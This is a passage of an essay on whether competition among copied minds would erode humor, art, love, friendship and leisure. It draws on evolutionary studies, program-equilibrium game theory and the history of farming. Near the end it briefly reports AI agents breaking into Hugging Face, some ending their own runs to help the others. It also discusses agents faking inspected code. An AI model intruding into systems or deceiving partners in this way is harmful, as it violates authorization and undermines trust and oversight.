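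The theory explains Agnew's pun less well. The batsman had failed to get his leg over the wicket, so the first interpretation was true. The only mistake was to assume that Agnew meant nothing else. The theory also doesn't easily explain why people laugh at a joke they have heard many times, since they already know where the false assumption is.

The evidence that mirth rewards people for correcting their beliefs is mostly indirect so far. *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* cites research showing that humor engages brain areas involved in detecting and resolving mismatches between what people expect and what they get. But older theories, in which humor comes from resolving a mismatch, predict the same brain activity without treating mirth as a reward. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* models how the mind gets a joke and tests the model with visual puns. The model may help explain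 why a pun is funny, but it doesn't show whether the pleasure improves anyone's reasoning.

A better test would check whether people who feel more mirth at their mistakes later catch more of them, and whether dulling that pleasure makes them catch fewer.

Future competitors would certainly need to find false assumptions, probably more than they would need to impress mates or make friends. But they could do this without humor. An emulation could have a second copy check its work, or run a program that listed its assumptions and tested each one. A copy might share the original's blind spots, so the reviewer would ideally be a different mind, but it wouldn't have to be amused. Mirth is useful to humans partly because nobody else can reward them every time they correct a private thought. As with play, an employer might be able to replace the pleasure with a dull urge to check for errors.

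Competition might eliminate jokes even if mirth survived. Hurley, Dennett and Adams compare jokes to sweets, which exploit a taste that evolved for something more useful. A comedian creates a false assumption only so that the audience can enjoy getting rid of it, which leaves them with no more true beliefs about the world than before. Competition would favor minds that enjoyed finding real errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in the accounts.

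## Art and music: studies of artists, twins and whole societies

A joke takes seconds to make, but a woodcarver may train for years before producing anything good. If art brings no benefit that makes up for this effort, competition should remove it sooner than it removes jokes. Researchers disagree about what the benefit is, and some doubt that there is one. They can look for a benefit by comparing artists with other people, and by studying people and societies that lack some kinds of art.

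### Explanations of art and music

Geoffrey Miller thinks art, like humor, shows potential mates that the artist has good genes, because painting or singing well takes creativity, concentration and dexterity. Straffon agrees that art is a display but thinks it conveys prestige. She argues that people choose partners mainly for direct benefits, such as resources and status, and that there is little evidence they choose them for their genes. Parents who arrange marriages, for example, tend to care more about hard work and a good family than about looks. Prestige also impresses rivals and allies, and people can gain it by owning or judging art as well as making it.

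Straffon suspects that visual art began with personal ornaments that identified the wearer to people outside the family. Ornaments could have made it easier to cooperate with allies and avoid fights with strangers.

In 2021, two groups of researchers published rival theories of why music evolved. Samuel Mehr and colleagues proposed that it evolved as a credible signal. In their account, a well-coordinated performance shows outsiders that a group can act together, and a song shows a baby that a parent is paying attention. Patrick Savage and colleagues proposed that music evolved because it bonds the people who make it together. It would do this even if nobody else were listening.

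Steven Pinker thinks art may have no function of its own. He regards our sense of beauty as a side effect of abilities that evolved for practical purposes, such as seeking status or making useful objects, according to *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2025). If he is right, art would survive competition only as long as competitors could not have those abilities without it.

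### Do artists have more partners?

Nettle and Clegg (2006), in *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans*, asked 425 British adults how many partners they had had since age 18. Among both men and women, professional and serious artists and poets reported more partners than hobbyists and people who produced neither art nor poetry. Artists and poets also tend to be more impulsive and reckless, which itself predicted more partners. Creative activity still predicted more partners after Nettle and Clegg accounted for this, but artists' lives may differ in other ways too.

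In *Status and mating success amongst visual artists* (2011), Clegg, Nettle and Miell reduced this problem by comparing artists with each other. They surveyed 236 visual artists and combined nine measures into a score for artistic success. They found that men with higher scores reported more partners, even after allowing for age and income, but found no such link among women. The more successful men also tended to have longer relationships, although the researchers had expected shorter ones.

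The score mixed what other people thought of the art with how much it mattered to the artist. Hours spent on art correlated with a man's number of partners (0.59), but the prices of his work and the number of days he had exhibited it did not correlate significantly. If women were responding to the quality of the art, prices and exhibitions should have mattered too. Straffon thinks the results show that status rather than creativity attracts partners. Clegg and colleagues had considered this explanation but argued that, for artists, success in their field can't be separated from creative acclaim.

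Men have also produced about ten times as much published art, literature and science as women, which Miller's theory predicts. But Clegg and colleagues note that social expectations may explain much of this gap, and Straffon points out that women make just as much art, even if they receive less public recognition.

Studies of attraction also have conflicting results. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited* found that musicality made people of both sexes more attractive. *The Collector Hypothesis* cites research in which musicians' profiles were no more attractive than other people's, and a study from Papua in which more creative men had fewer partners and children.

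### Do artists have more children?

For selection, what counts is descendants. Nettle and Clegg found no link between creative activity and number of children, but contraception could hide one in modern Britain. Sorokowski and colleagues therefore interviewed 231 men of the Asmat and Kamoro peoples of Papua, who have large families and hold carvers in high regard. Any man may learn to carve if he wants to and has the basic skills. The 101 carvers had 4.45 children on average, and the 130 other men had 3.64. The difference shrank, and then reversed, as the researchers took more into account:

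| What the comparison holds constant | Carvers' extra children |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 |
| Age | 0.62 |
| Age, allowing for its effect to level off | 0.52 |
| Age, conscientiousness, creativity and coordination | −0.16 |

The figure of 0.52 just missed statistical significance, and the last figure could easily be zero. The researchers measured creativity by how many uses for a stone a man could name in 30 seconds.

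The table suggests that carvers don't have more children than equally creative men who don't carve, although they should if women judged men's creativity by their carvings. Creativity and conscientiousness may instead benefit men in other ways, with carving as a by-product, which fits Pinker's view. But learning to carve might also make men more creative and conscientious, and a single round of interviews cannot show which came first.

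The sample is also too small to rule out an advantage that would matter in evolution. The plausible range for the last figure is from about 0.7 fewer children to 0.4 more, and 0.4 more would be an advantage of about 12 percent. Even a much smaller advantage would add up over many generations, as in the two-type calculation.

The largest test, *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2015), studied more than 10,000 Swedish twins. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the twins took tests of how well they could distinguish pitches, melodies and rhythms. They also rated their musical achievement from 1 (no involvement in music) to 7 (major recognition as a professional).

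Men with higher musical achievement had slightly more children, but the correlation (0.09) accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences in family size. The other links between music and mating were either not significant or in the opposite direction. For example, men and women with greater musical aptitude first had sex at a later age.

Mosing and colleagues studied twins to estimate the influence of genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so genes probably matter if identical twins are more alike. For musical achievement, the correlation between brothers was 0.70 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. They estimated that genes accounted for 57 percent of the variation among men, but could not show that the same genes also led to more children.

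Another part of Miller's theory had more support. Musical aptitude was correlated with intelligence, and among men about two-thirds of that correlation came from genes that affected both. Musical aptitude is therefore some evidence of intelligence, as it must be to serve as a display of it, but it did not lead to more partners. The shared genes also fit the by-product view, since selection for intelligence would also have improved musical ability.

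Sweden today is an imperfect guide to the past, and *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* notes that most of the twin study's measures were not designed for this purpose. Mosing and colleagues themselves suggest that musicians may attract better partners rather than more of them. But if music had been mainly a courtship display, one would expect clearer evidence of that in a sample this large.

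### Singing to groups and to babies

Sorokowski and colleagues consider most theories about the evolution of art speculative, but they think social bonding is well supported as an explanation for music and dance. The effect of the music is hard to isolate because people who sing together also spend time together. In 2015, Eiluned Pearce, Jacques Launay and Robin Dunbar therefore compared new adult-education classes in singing with classes in crafts and creative writing. In the first month, the singers' feelings of closeness rose much more during a class than those of people in the other classes. After seven months, people in the other classes felt just as close to their groups as the singers did.

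Singing may therefore mostly save time. It would help teams of strangers who had to trust each other within days much more than colleagues who had worked together for years. Copies of the same emulation might not need it at all, since they would share their memories from before they were copied.

The theory that songs show attention to babies has some support from the BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people of the Congo Basin. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* reports that women looking for food were more likely to sing when they were carrying a baby than when someone else was looking after it. *Individual differences in infants' early home music environment* explains that singing holds babies' attention well because it is slower and more regular than speech. The BaYaka women could sing while they worked, so singing may have taken little or no time away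 from finding food.

### People who take little pleasure in music

Some people hear music normally but get almost no pleasure from it, a condition called musical anhedonia. In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) gave 9,169 Swedish twins a questionnaire on how much they enjoyed music. Scores ranged from 20 to 100 and averaged 71, with a long tail of low scores.

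Genes accounted for an estimated 54 percent of the variation in how much people enjoyed music. About 70 percent of this genetic influence was unrelated to how well people could hear differences in music or how strongly they responded to rewards in general, so a person can get little enjoyment from music and still hear it well and enjoy other things.

If Pinker is right that music is a by-product, competition might eliminate our enjoyment of it. A by-product such as the redness of blood is safe because the molecule that carries oxygen can't easily be another color, but enjoyment of music seems easier to separate from the rest of the mind. If some people already have little of it and otherwise think and feel much as others do, an employer could select such people for copying, or a mind that could edit itself might remove its own enjoyment of music.

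The variation also suggests that a weak taste for music was never a serious disadvantage for our ancestors, or selection would probably have made it rarer. It could still have been a small one. People who don't enjoy music live among people who do, and may benefit from festivals and friendships that music helped to create. Finding out whether a society needs music would require studying a whole society without it.

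### The Northern Aché

Every known society has music, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay have done without two of its most common uses, dancing and lullabies. The Northern Aché are an Indigenous people who used to be nomadic hunter-gatherers, and they number about 800, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025). The anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than 120 months among them between 1977 and 2020 and never saw anyone dancing or anyone singing to a baby. He reported this in 2025 with Manvir Singh, whose earlier research had suggested that both practices were universal.

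Northern Aché parents still calmed their crying babies with playful speech, funny faces, smiles and giggling, according to UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors*. Singh thinks the parents would have found lullabies useful too.

Apart from church singing that missionaries introduced, adults sang only on their own. Men sang mainly about hunting and women about dead relatives. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025) includes translations of two songs from 1978. In one, a man recalls the tapirs and peccaries he has killed. In the other, a woman mourns her parents and brother, and says she no longer hears her father's axe. Neither song bonds a group of singers or soothes a child. The hunting song fits Straffon's theory, since good hunters have high status in forager societies, but the lament is harder to see as a display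 of prestige.

Singh and Hill think the ancestors of the Northern Aché had both dance and lullabies. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) reports that the Southern Aché still dance together and play flutes. Genetic evidence suggests that the Northern Aché are related to earlier farming communities, whose other descendants have both dance and lullabies.

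The most likely cause of the loss is a population bottleneck, a period in which few people survive. A custom disappears if everyone who practices it dies before someone else learns it, and an epidemic can easily cause this in a small group. The Northern Aché may instead have given up dance and lullabies when they moved to reservations in the twentieth century, as they did puberty ceremonies and hunting magic. In *Hunter-gatherer material world under threat among the Aché of Alto Paraná (Paraguay)*, Falquina Aparicio, Hattori and colleagues (2026) describe a history of persecution and genocide, which would have disrupted teaching in either case.

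Neither explanation involves competition of the kind Bostrom describes. The best evidence against competition as the cause is that the Northern Aché also lost the ability to make fire. They kept sticks burning because they could not start new fires. Making fire is plainly useful, so selection is very unlikely to have removed it. If the Northern Aché could lose fire-making by accident, they could lose dance the same way, so the loss of dance is not evidence that dance was useless.

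The case shows that people can raise children and live together for decades without lullabies or dance, but a group that danced might have cooperated better. The Northern Aché suffered so much from disease and violence that comparing their population with other groups' would reveal little about whether they were worse off without these practices.

Nobody seems to have reinvented the lullaby. The adults knew how to sing, the children imitated their songs, and there were always babies to calm, yet in 43 years Hill never saw a parent sing to calm a baby. This counts against the expectation that art will return by itself whenever conditions allow. Singh adds that humans may still have evolved adaptations for dancing and for responding to lullabies, but that these depend on culture more than he had thought.

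Emulations could go through an even narrower bottleneck. If employers made millions of copies of a few people, almost everyone would share those few people's tastes. If none of the people copied happened to care for music, their copies might neither make it nor listen to old recordings, even if music would have made them better workers.

### Which kinds of art would competitors keep?

No single function explains all the art people make, and some of the proposed functions would not apply to competitors that copied themselves. They would have no use for courtship displays, and copies of adults would have no babies to soothe with songs. They might still want to show which group they belonged to, but a digital signature would do this faster than an ornament and be harder to forge. Prestige could last longer as a motive for art, unless competitors trusted audits more than art.

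Teams of strangers are the best remaining case for music surviving competition. An hour of singing together could easily be worth the time if it saved them weeks of getting acquainted. But they would have a reason to stop once they knew each other, and the song would only have to be good enough to get everyone to join in.

Making art for others may survive competition more easily than enjoying it. If a composer spent a year on a piece and a million emulations listened to it, the composer would have spent about 32 seconds per listener. But an emulation that stopped work for half an hour of a 12-hour day to listen would lose 4 percent of its working time. In the two-type calculation, the ratio of listeners to pure workers would then halve about every 24 periods, unless the music made the listeners more productive. Background music would be more likely to survive, because it need not interrupt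 work.

A few composers could therefore supply a whole population, but amateurs who sang or painted for themselves would have to find their own time for it. Recordings have already replaced some amateur singing. *One size (doesn't) fit all* describes Baniwa women of the Northwest Amazon who remembered the many lullabies their mothers and grandmothers had sung. When their own babies had trouble sleeping, playing the radio or a song on a phone seemed easier to them.

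The recordings got babies to sleep, but the women came to see the loss of singing as one reason why their children developed more slowly and spoke Portuguese instead of Baniwa. They may be wrong about the cause, since many small languages are declining for other reasons. But a substitute can fail in this way if an activity has several functions and people notice only one. The women decided to use their phones to record the old songs from their grandmothers and aunts, learn them together, and sing their children to sleep again.

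Competition is less likely to eliminate useful design than art for its own sake. Asmat and Kamoro carvers decorate shields, canoes and tools as well as making figures and ritual masks. Competition would reward whoever found a canoe shape that moved better through water, but it would reward the carving on the side only if that brought the owner some other benefit, such as prestige. Emulations would likewise still need clear diagrams and well-planned machines, and an eye for proportion might help them design both. They could go on making some beautiful things, but only where the beautiful design was also efficient.

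## Love and friendship: what attachment achieves

Unlike a carver who quits for better-paid work, a spouse or friend who leaves for a better offer harms whoever was relying on them. People who foresee this may never rely on anyone. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that love solves this problem by acting as a commitment device, something that makes a promise credible by removing the wish or the power to break it.

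*The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) explains the argument with Frank's analogy of a rented apartment. A landlord would like to replace the tenant whenever someone offers more rent, and the tenant would like to move whenever a similar apartment costs less. If both could do so at any time, neither could count on the other for long enough to make moving in worthwhile. A lease penalizes whoever breaks it, so both can rely on the arrangement.

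Couples face the same problem. In *Crazy Love*, Pinker (2008) imagines rational shoppers who each settle for the best partner they have found so far. Sooner or later someone more desirable moves in next door, and a partner who always wants the best available will leave. Anyone who expected this would be foolish to start a family with such a person. Frank's solution is a partner whose attachment never depended on a comparison with others.

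### A partnership in numbers

Suppose two people are thinking of living together. Each has to put in 24 units at the start, by moving house and turning down other chances, and each gets back 30 if they stay together. There is a 60 percent chance that one of them will soon receive a better offer, and it is equally likely to be either. Someone who takes the offer gets back 34 instead of 30, after the expense of starting again. The person left behind gets back nothing. On average, a person's net gain is:

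| | Partner ignores offers | Partner takes offers |
|---|---|---|
| Person ignores offers | 6 | −3 |
| Person takes offers | 7.2 | −1.8 |

Two people who ignore offers gain 6 units each, while two who take them lose 1.8 each and would do better to stay single. By ignoring offers, each person gives up a 30 percent chance of gaining 4 more units but avoids a 30 percent chance of losing 30. If both took offers, they would do as well as if both ignored them only if leaving brought back 60 units instead of 34.

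But whatever the partner does, a person who takes offers gets 1.2 more than one who ignores them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by letting the other down, but both do worse if both do it than if neither does. A person would therefore gain by pretending to be in love, so love can solve the problem only if it is hard to fake. Pinker points to signs that people can't easily control, such as a racing heart and flushed skin.

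### Does love ignore other offers?

Gelbart and colleagues cite two experiments that fit Frank's argument. In one, people prompted to feel love were better at suppressing thoughts of an attractive alternative. In the other, they paid less attention to attractive photographs. Both effects were brief and measured in a laboratory, so they don't show whether love helps people resist temptation over years of marriage.

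Gelbart and colleagues therefore tested whether love persists when a person has good alternatives. They asked people to describe themselves, their partner and their ideal partner, and calculated how many other people would fit that ideal less well than the partner did. In samples of 191 and 522 American couples, people whose partners outranked more of the alternatives reported more love. In a third study, they followed 166 couples for about a year and found that love tended to decline when the partner's rank fell. In a fourth study of 8,805 people, the pattern appeared in all 44 countries.

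The researchers conclude that love is weakest when, on Frank's theory, couples most need it. This is a problem for any version of the theory in which love does not depend on alternative partners. But the link between alternatives and love was modest, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, so alternatives accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in love. An attachment that weakens slightly when a better match appears can still stop someone from leaving. The researchers also calculated people's alternatives from questionnaires and did not observe how anyone responded to a real offer.

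Gelbart and colleagues suggest that love works mainly by discouraging rivals. One of their examples is Liu Yuchen, a former Olympian who proposed to his partner in public at the 2024 Paris Olympics. His ring came from a company that lets each customer buy only one in a lifetime, so everyone else knew he could never give them such a ring, even if his feelings changed.

In their last study, single people rated 23 acts of love. The more an act suggested that someone was in love, the less other people wanted to pursue that person, almost point for point. The situations were imaginary, but if the reactions are a good guide to real behavior, it is the public act that binds the couple. An agent could then bind itself by the same act without feeling anything.

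### Chosen and assigned partners

Attachment might also make people better partners while they stay. Ihle, Kempenaers and Forstmeier (2015), in *Fitness Benefits of Mate Choice for Compatibility in a Socially Monogamous Species*, tested this in zebra finches, small songbirds that pair for life and raise their young together. They let 160 birds choose partners and identified the pairs by which birds preened each other. Half of the females kept the male they had chosen. The others each received a male that another female had chosen, so the assigned males should have been just as attractive on average.

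The pairs spent some months in separate cages and then bred in shared aviaries. Out of 50 pairs of each kind, 46 chosen pairs and 38 assigned pairs stayed together. Birds in these chosen pairs had 37 percent more young that reached independence. The difference was statistically significant for males but not for females.

| | Chosen pairs | Assigned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clutches with an infertile egg | 8% | 23% |
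| Embryos that died before hatching | 20% | 22% |
| Chicks that died after hatching | 32% | 52% |
| Nest checks on hatching days that found the male there | 42% | 30% |

The researchers had earlier swapped eggs between nests and found that deaths before hatching depended mostly on the genetic parents, while deaths after hatching depended mostly on the birds that raised the chicks. Only deaths after hatching differed between the two groups, so the chosen pairs probably benefited from better care rather than better-matched genes.

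*The Fitness Effects of Love* (Roberts, 2015) presents the experiment as evidence about love, but Ihle and colleagues measured compatibility and care. The assigned birds may have coordinated badly, or they may have put less effort into a partner they hadn't chosen. The second explanation fits better. Assigned males were at the nest less on hatching days and courted other females more, whereas a measure of how physically close and synchronized pairs were barely predicted their success. Lack of effort is closer than poor coordination to what people would call a lack of love. But it differs from the problem Frank described, because all the pairs in these figures had stayed together.

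People show no such clear benefit. Sorokowski, Groyecka and colleagues (2017), in *Free mate choice does not influence reproductive success in humans*, compared arranged and freely chosen marriages among the Bhotiya of the Himalayas, the Tsimane' of Bolivia and the Yali of West Papua. Couples in the two kinds of marriage did not differ significantly in how many living children they had or how many of their children had died. The data favored the hypothesis of no difference by about 7 to 1 for living children, but by only 2.5 to 1 for deaths.

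Couples in arranged marriages are much less mismatched than finches paired at random. Parents may choose well, the couple may have a say, and grandparents can help if the couple cares for its children badly. The comparison is also about choice rather than love, because spouses may come to love a partner their parents chose.

For *Love Influences Reproductive Success in Humans* (2017), Sorokowski, Sorokowska and colleagues interviewed 159 married Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who mostly choose their own partners and often divorce. They asked about passion, intimacy and commitment, including whether the person saw the marriage as permanent. People who reported more commitment had more children from their current marriage, with a correlation of 0.26. The link remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass, but when they tested the sexes separately, it was significant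 only for men. Women who reported more passion had more children, while those who reported more intimacy had fewer.

This doesn't show that commitment led to more children, because having children may make people more committed. A long marriage also gives a couple more time to have children and to grow attached, and the researchers adjusted for age but not for length of marriage. If love improved care, as choice seems to have done in the finches, committed parents should have lost fewer children, but the researchers found no such link.

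### Parents and friends

A baby can't pay for its care or sue a negligent parent, so whoever raises it needs some other motive. Neglect can also do harm quickly. Most of the finch chicks that died did so within a day or two of hatching, presumably from hunger. In research by the anthropologist Frank Marlowe, cited in the Hadza study, mothers with infants gathered food less efficiently and their husbands did more to make up for it. Other researchers question whether a father's presence makes children more likely to survive. Neither the finch finding nor Marlowe's shows how far love motivated the care.

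Friends can act as insurance. Suppose an agent earns 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, has a bad year one time in ten, and can't save. If it needs 50 a year to keep going, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years alone. If two such agents share their income, each has 60 when only one of them has a bad year. They fail only if both have a bad year at once, so their chance of lasting ten years rises to about 90 percent.

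Each friend is tempted to leave just when the other needs help. A lender would hesitate too, because someone in serious trouble is a poor risk. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called this the banker's paradox and suggested that friendship evolved partly to solve it. Someone who sees a friend as irreplaceable has a reason to help even if repayment is unlikely.

Vampire bats insure each other in a similar way. A bat can starve after two or three nights without blood, and in the 1980s the biologist Gerald Wilkinson found that well-fed bats regurgitate blood for hungry ones, mostly for relatives and regular companions. This is evidence that familiar animals share risks, though it can't show whether they feel anything like affection.

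Copies of one mind would be poor insurance for each other. If a thousand copies of an accountant all did the same work, they would all have a bad year when demand for that work fell. They would be safer with friends who did something else.

### Contracts and reputation

A contract could keep partners together without any feelings, doing the job Frank thought love does. In the example, someone who leaves gains 4 units, so an exit fee of 5 would keep both partners together. Allen (2005) argues in *Marriage as an Institution* that marriage developed to solve contracting problems, most of which arise from having children. Legal contracts also protect people who fear being the only one to keep a promise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that each party's commitment to honor a contract depends on the other's commitment to do the same.

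But courts can enforce only what they can check. A judge can establish that a spouse moved out, but can hardly establish that they stopped listening or became careless with the children. The assigned finches stayed together and still lost half their chicks, so a contract that only forbade leaving would not have helped them.

Reputation covers some of these gaps, because neighbors and colleagues notice things that nobody could prove in court. In the example, a person would stay if leaving damaged their reputation by more than 4 units. Public promises make leaving more damaging, and Gelbart and colleagues think public acts of love do the same.

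Copied minds might have unusually strong reasons to protect their reputations. If employers judged a million copies by the conduct of each one, a single betrayal could harm them all. Even a copy that was about to shut down might then behave well for the sake of the others. But a copy could still betray a partner if nobody else found out, or if it gained more than all the others would lose.

### Agents that read each other's code

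Contracts and reputation make betrayal expensive, while programs that can read each other might be able to rule it out in advance. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this could work in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once:

1. Each player writes a program and gives it to a shared computer.
2. Each program can read the other's text before it acts.
3. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.
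4. The texts match, so both programs cooperate.

In the partnership example, cooperating means ignoring offers and defecting means taking them. Two players who submit this program gain 6 each. If one of them switches to a program that takes offers, the texts no longer match, so the other program takes offers too, and the player who switched gets −1.8. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, and it requires no court, reputation or affection.

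*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the identical-text program dates from the 1980s, but Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the example, this minimum is −1.8.

Some of those outcomes are unfair. For example, one partner might ignore all offers while the other tosses a coin to decide whether to ignore them. The first would gain 1.5 on average and the second 6.6. The right programs could make this arrangement stable. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Readable code makes loyalty possible, but the agents still have to settle on a good arrangement.

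The identical-text program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Copies of a mind would match only at the moment of copying, because they would immediately start to form different memories.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that can cooperate with differently written ones. With a small probability, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains why two such programs don't simulate each other forever. At some level of the simulation, one of them cooperates without simulating the other. The program simulating it then cooperates too,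 and so on back to the start. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

Another program searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, two of these programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

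All of these programs depend on seeing the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information, such as that the other agent belongs to the same family of models. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation increased with transparency. When the programs had no information about each other, they faced the ordinary dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

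Emulations might be hard to read even if they hid nothing. Their code would describe billions of brain cells, and no single line would show whether the person was loyal. A partner could simulate the person, but 20 steps would mean running 20 whole minds. An emulation that suspected it was being simulated might also behave better than usual.

Agents could also change their code after inspection. Tennenholtz assumes that the shared computer runs exactly the text that the programs read. An agent on its own hardware could show its partner a loyal program and then run another. In the example, it would gain 7.2 and its partner would lose 3. To prevent this, the agents would need hardware that neither could alter, or a third party to monitor it, and both would have to trust the builder or the monitor. The agents must also act as their programs dictate. Tennenholtz's computer only works out each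 player's action, and he assumes that the player carries it out.

Artificial agents sometimes cooperate without such guarantees. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to reports that Duclaux and colleagues mention, some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. But these agents were working toward the same goal, so they may have had little to gain by betraying each other.

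### Romantic, parental and friendly love among copied minds

Romantic love helps couples form, have children and stay together to raise them. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* lists love among the most common reasons people give for having sex, and before contraception, sex often led to pregnancy. Minds that copied themselves would not need any of this. Two of them might still want to share a home or a business, but a contract would usually be enough.

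Emulations of people would presumably start out able to fall in love, but love takes time. In the two-type calculation, the number of agents who spent an hour of each 12-hour day with a partner would halve relative to pure workers every 12 periods, unless that hour made them about 9 percent more productive the rest of the time. An employer might also prefer to copy people who seldom fell in love. Some of what disappeared would be harmful. Pinker notes that the lack of self-control that makes a lover's promises credible can also make his threats credible, and some jealous lovers carry them out.

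Most new minds would not need parental love, because a copy of an adult doesn't need to be raised. The few children who grew up to be copied would still need care, and its quality would matter a great deal, since any harm to them would reappear in every copy. The time their parents spent would be negligible when divided among a million copies, as with a playful childhood.

Paid carers could do some of this work, but a contract for good parenting is hard to enforce when the child is too young to report neglect, so parents who cared about the child for its own sake might remain the most reliable choice. The love that survived could be much like the love people value now, but almost nobody would experience it as a parent.

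Friendship has the best prospects, because copied minds would still have bad years and face dangers their contracts didn't cover. Rivals for resources might also want permanent allies. But copying would make some friends easier to replace. In the partnership example, attachment is advantageous because the person left behind loses 30 units. If an abandoned agent could hire another copy of the same partner and lose only 1 unit, two agents who took offers would gain 6.9 each, more than the 6 they would get by ignoring the offers. Loyalty would then matter most between partners who had learned things about each other that a new copy wouldn't know.

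Agents who could verify each other's commitments could have loyalty without affection. A program that can't leave is a dependable ally even if it feels nothing, but people also want their friends to care about them. Affection would be more likely to survive among agents who kept their code private, because they would have to judge each other as people do, by how a friend behaved when it could have gained by leaving.

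## Work and leisure in the historical record

Friendship, play and music take free time. If competition removes whatever doesn't help people survive and multiply, free time should have shrunk when one way of life displaced another. The largest such change was from foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering wild food) to farming. Nobody planned it, so it can serve as a natural experiment.

### Why farming spread

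Farming began independently in several parts of the world from about 12,500 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago it had become the main way of life. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that an hour of work yielded about 1,041 kilocalories from farming cereals and about 1,662 from foraging. He counted the time spent husking and grinding grain, as well as the work that went into seed and into grain that spoiled in storage. At these rates, someone who needed 2,500 kilocalories a day could get them from an hour and a half of foraging or two hours and 24 minutes of farming.

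The estimates come from a small number of recent peoples, but most of the likely errors make early farming look better compared with foraging than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and better crops, which the first farmers lacked, and recent foragers live on poorer land than many prehistoric ones did.

Bowles thinks people started farming because planting a few crops let a family give up its least rewarding foraging. This doesn't explain full-time farming, which meant giving up the most rewarding foraging too. He suggests that full-time farming made sense in a few places with unusual conditions, and that the farmers there then outgrew or defeated their neighbors. Farming fed more people from the same land, and families who moved less found children easier to raise. Farmers also had a reason to arm themselves, because they had stores and livestock to protect.

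Birth rates probably rose a great deal when people began farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate, based on cemeteries, that women in the Levant went from having 4.5 children to 10. But the children may have been less healthy. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with what their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, people from the Neolithic, when farming began, were 3.8 centimeters shorter than people from earlier periods.

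The height difference fell to 2.8 centimeters and was no longer statistically significant when Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry. Only 23 of the skeletons came from before the Neolithic. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* notes that foragers and farmers differed less in many regions, and *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that people in many places began getting smaller before they farmed.

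A group can grow even if its children are less healthy, as long as it has enough of them. *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (Page, Viguier and colleagues, 2016) reports this pattern among the Agta, foragers in the northern Philippines, some of whom have settled and taken up farm work. Settled Agta had more infections and lost more of their children, but still had greater reproductive success.

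*Demography of grandmothering* puts the average number of births at 7.7 for settled Agta mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. Settled mothers would therefore raise more children unless their children were at least 14 percent less likely to survive. An advantage of 10 percent per generation would double the ratio of farmers to foragers about every seven generations, or roughly two centuries.

### Replacement without a choice

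Farming spread across Europe mainly because farmers migrated. Yeni Şafak's *Ancient DNA reveals Anatolian farmers reshaped Europe's genetic makeup* (2026) reports that between 6500 and 4000 BC, descendants of farmers from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, replaced 70 to 100 percent of local ancestry in most regions.

Foragers could also have learned to farm. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* notes that earlier estimates of how much this sped up the spread of farming ranged from nothing to about 40 percent, and its new model supports the low end. According to Penn State, so few foragers became farmers each year that they barely affected the speed of the spread, and less than 3 percent of mating was between the two groups.

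The spread of farming resembles Bostrom's scenario, in which one type displaces another whether or not anyone prefers the result. Assadi also uses it as his historical example. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

The replacement was slow and had exceptions. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* dates the arrival of Anatolian ancestry to about 8,700 years ago in the Balkans but only 5,900 years ago in Denmark. In the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, forager populations survived for another 3,000 years, according to Archaeology's *How Hunter-Gatherers Persisted in Northwestern Europe’s Wetlands* (2026). The land had plenty of wild food and was unsuitable for farming, so farmers had little reason to take it. Chen (2026) reports in *Chinese scientists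 trace local origins of early millet farmers in northern China* that the early millet farmers there were local people rather than newcomers.

Farming spread because farmers had more children and produced more food per hectare than foragers, and their longer working hours were a side effect. A way of farming that took less work would presumably have spread even faster. The transition to farming therefore shows that competition can spread a way of life that leaves less free time, but not that competition selects against free time itself.

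### The Agta study

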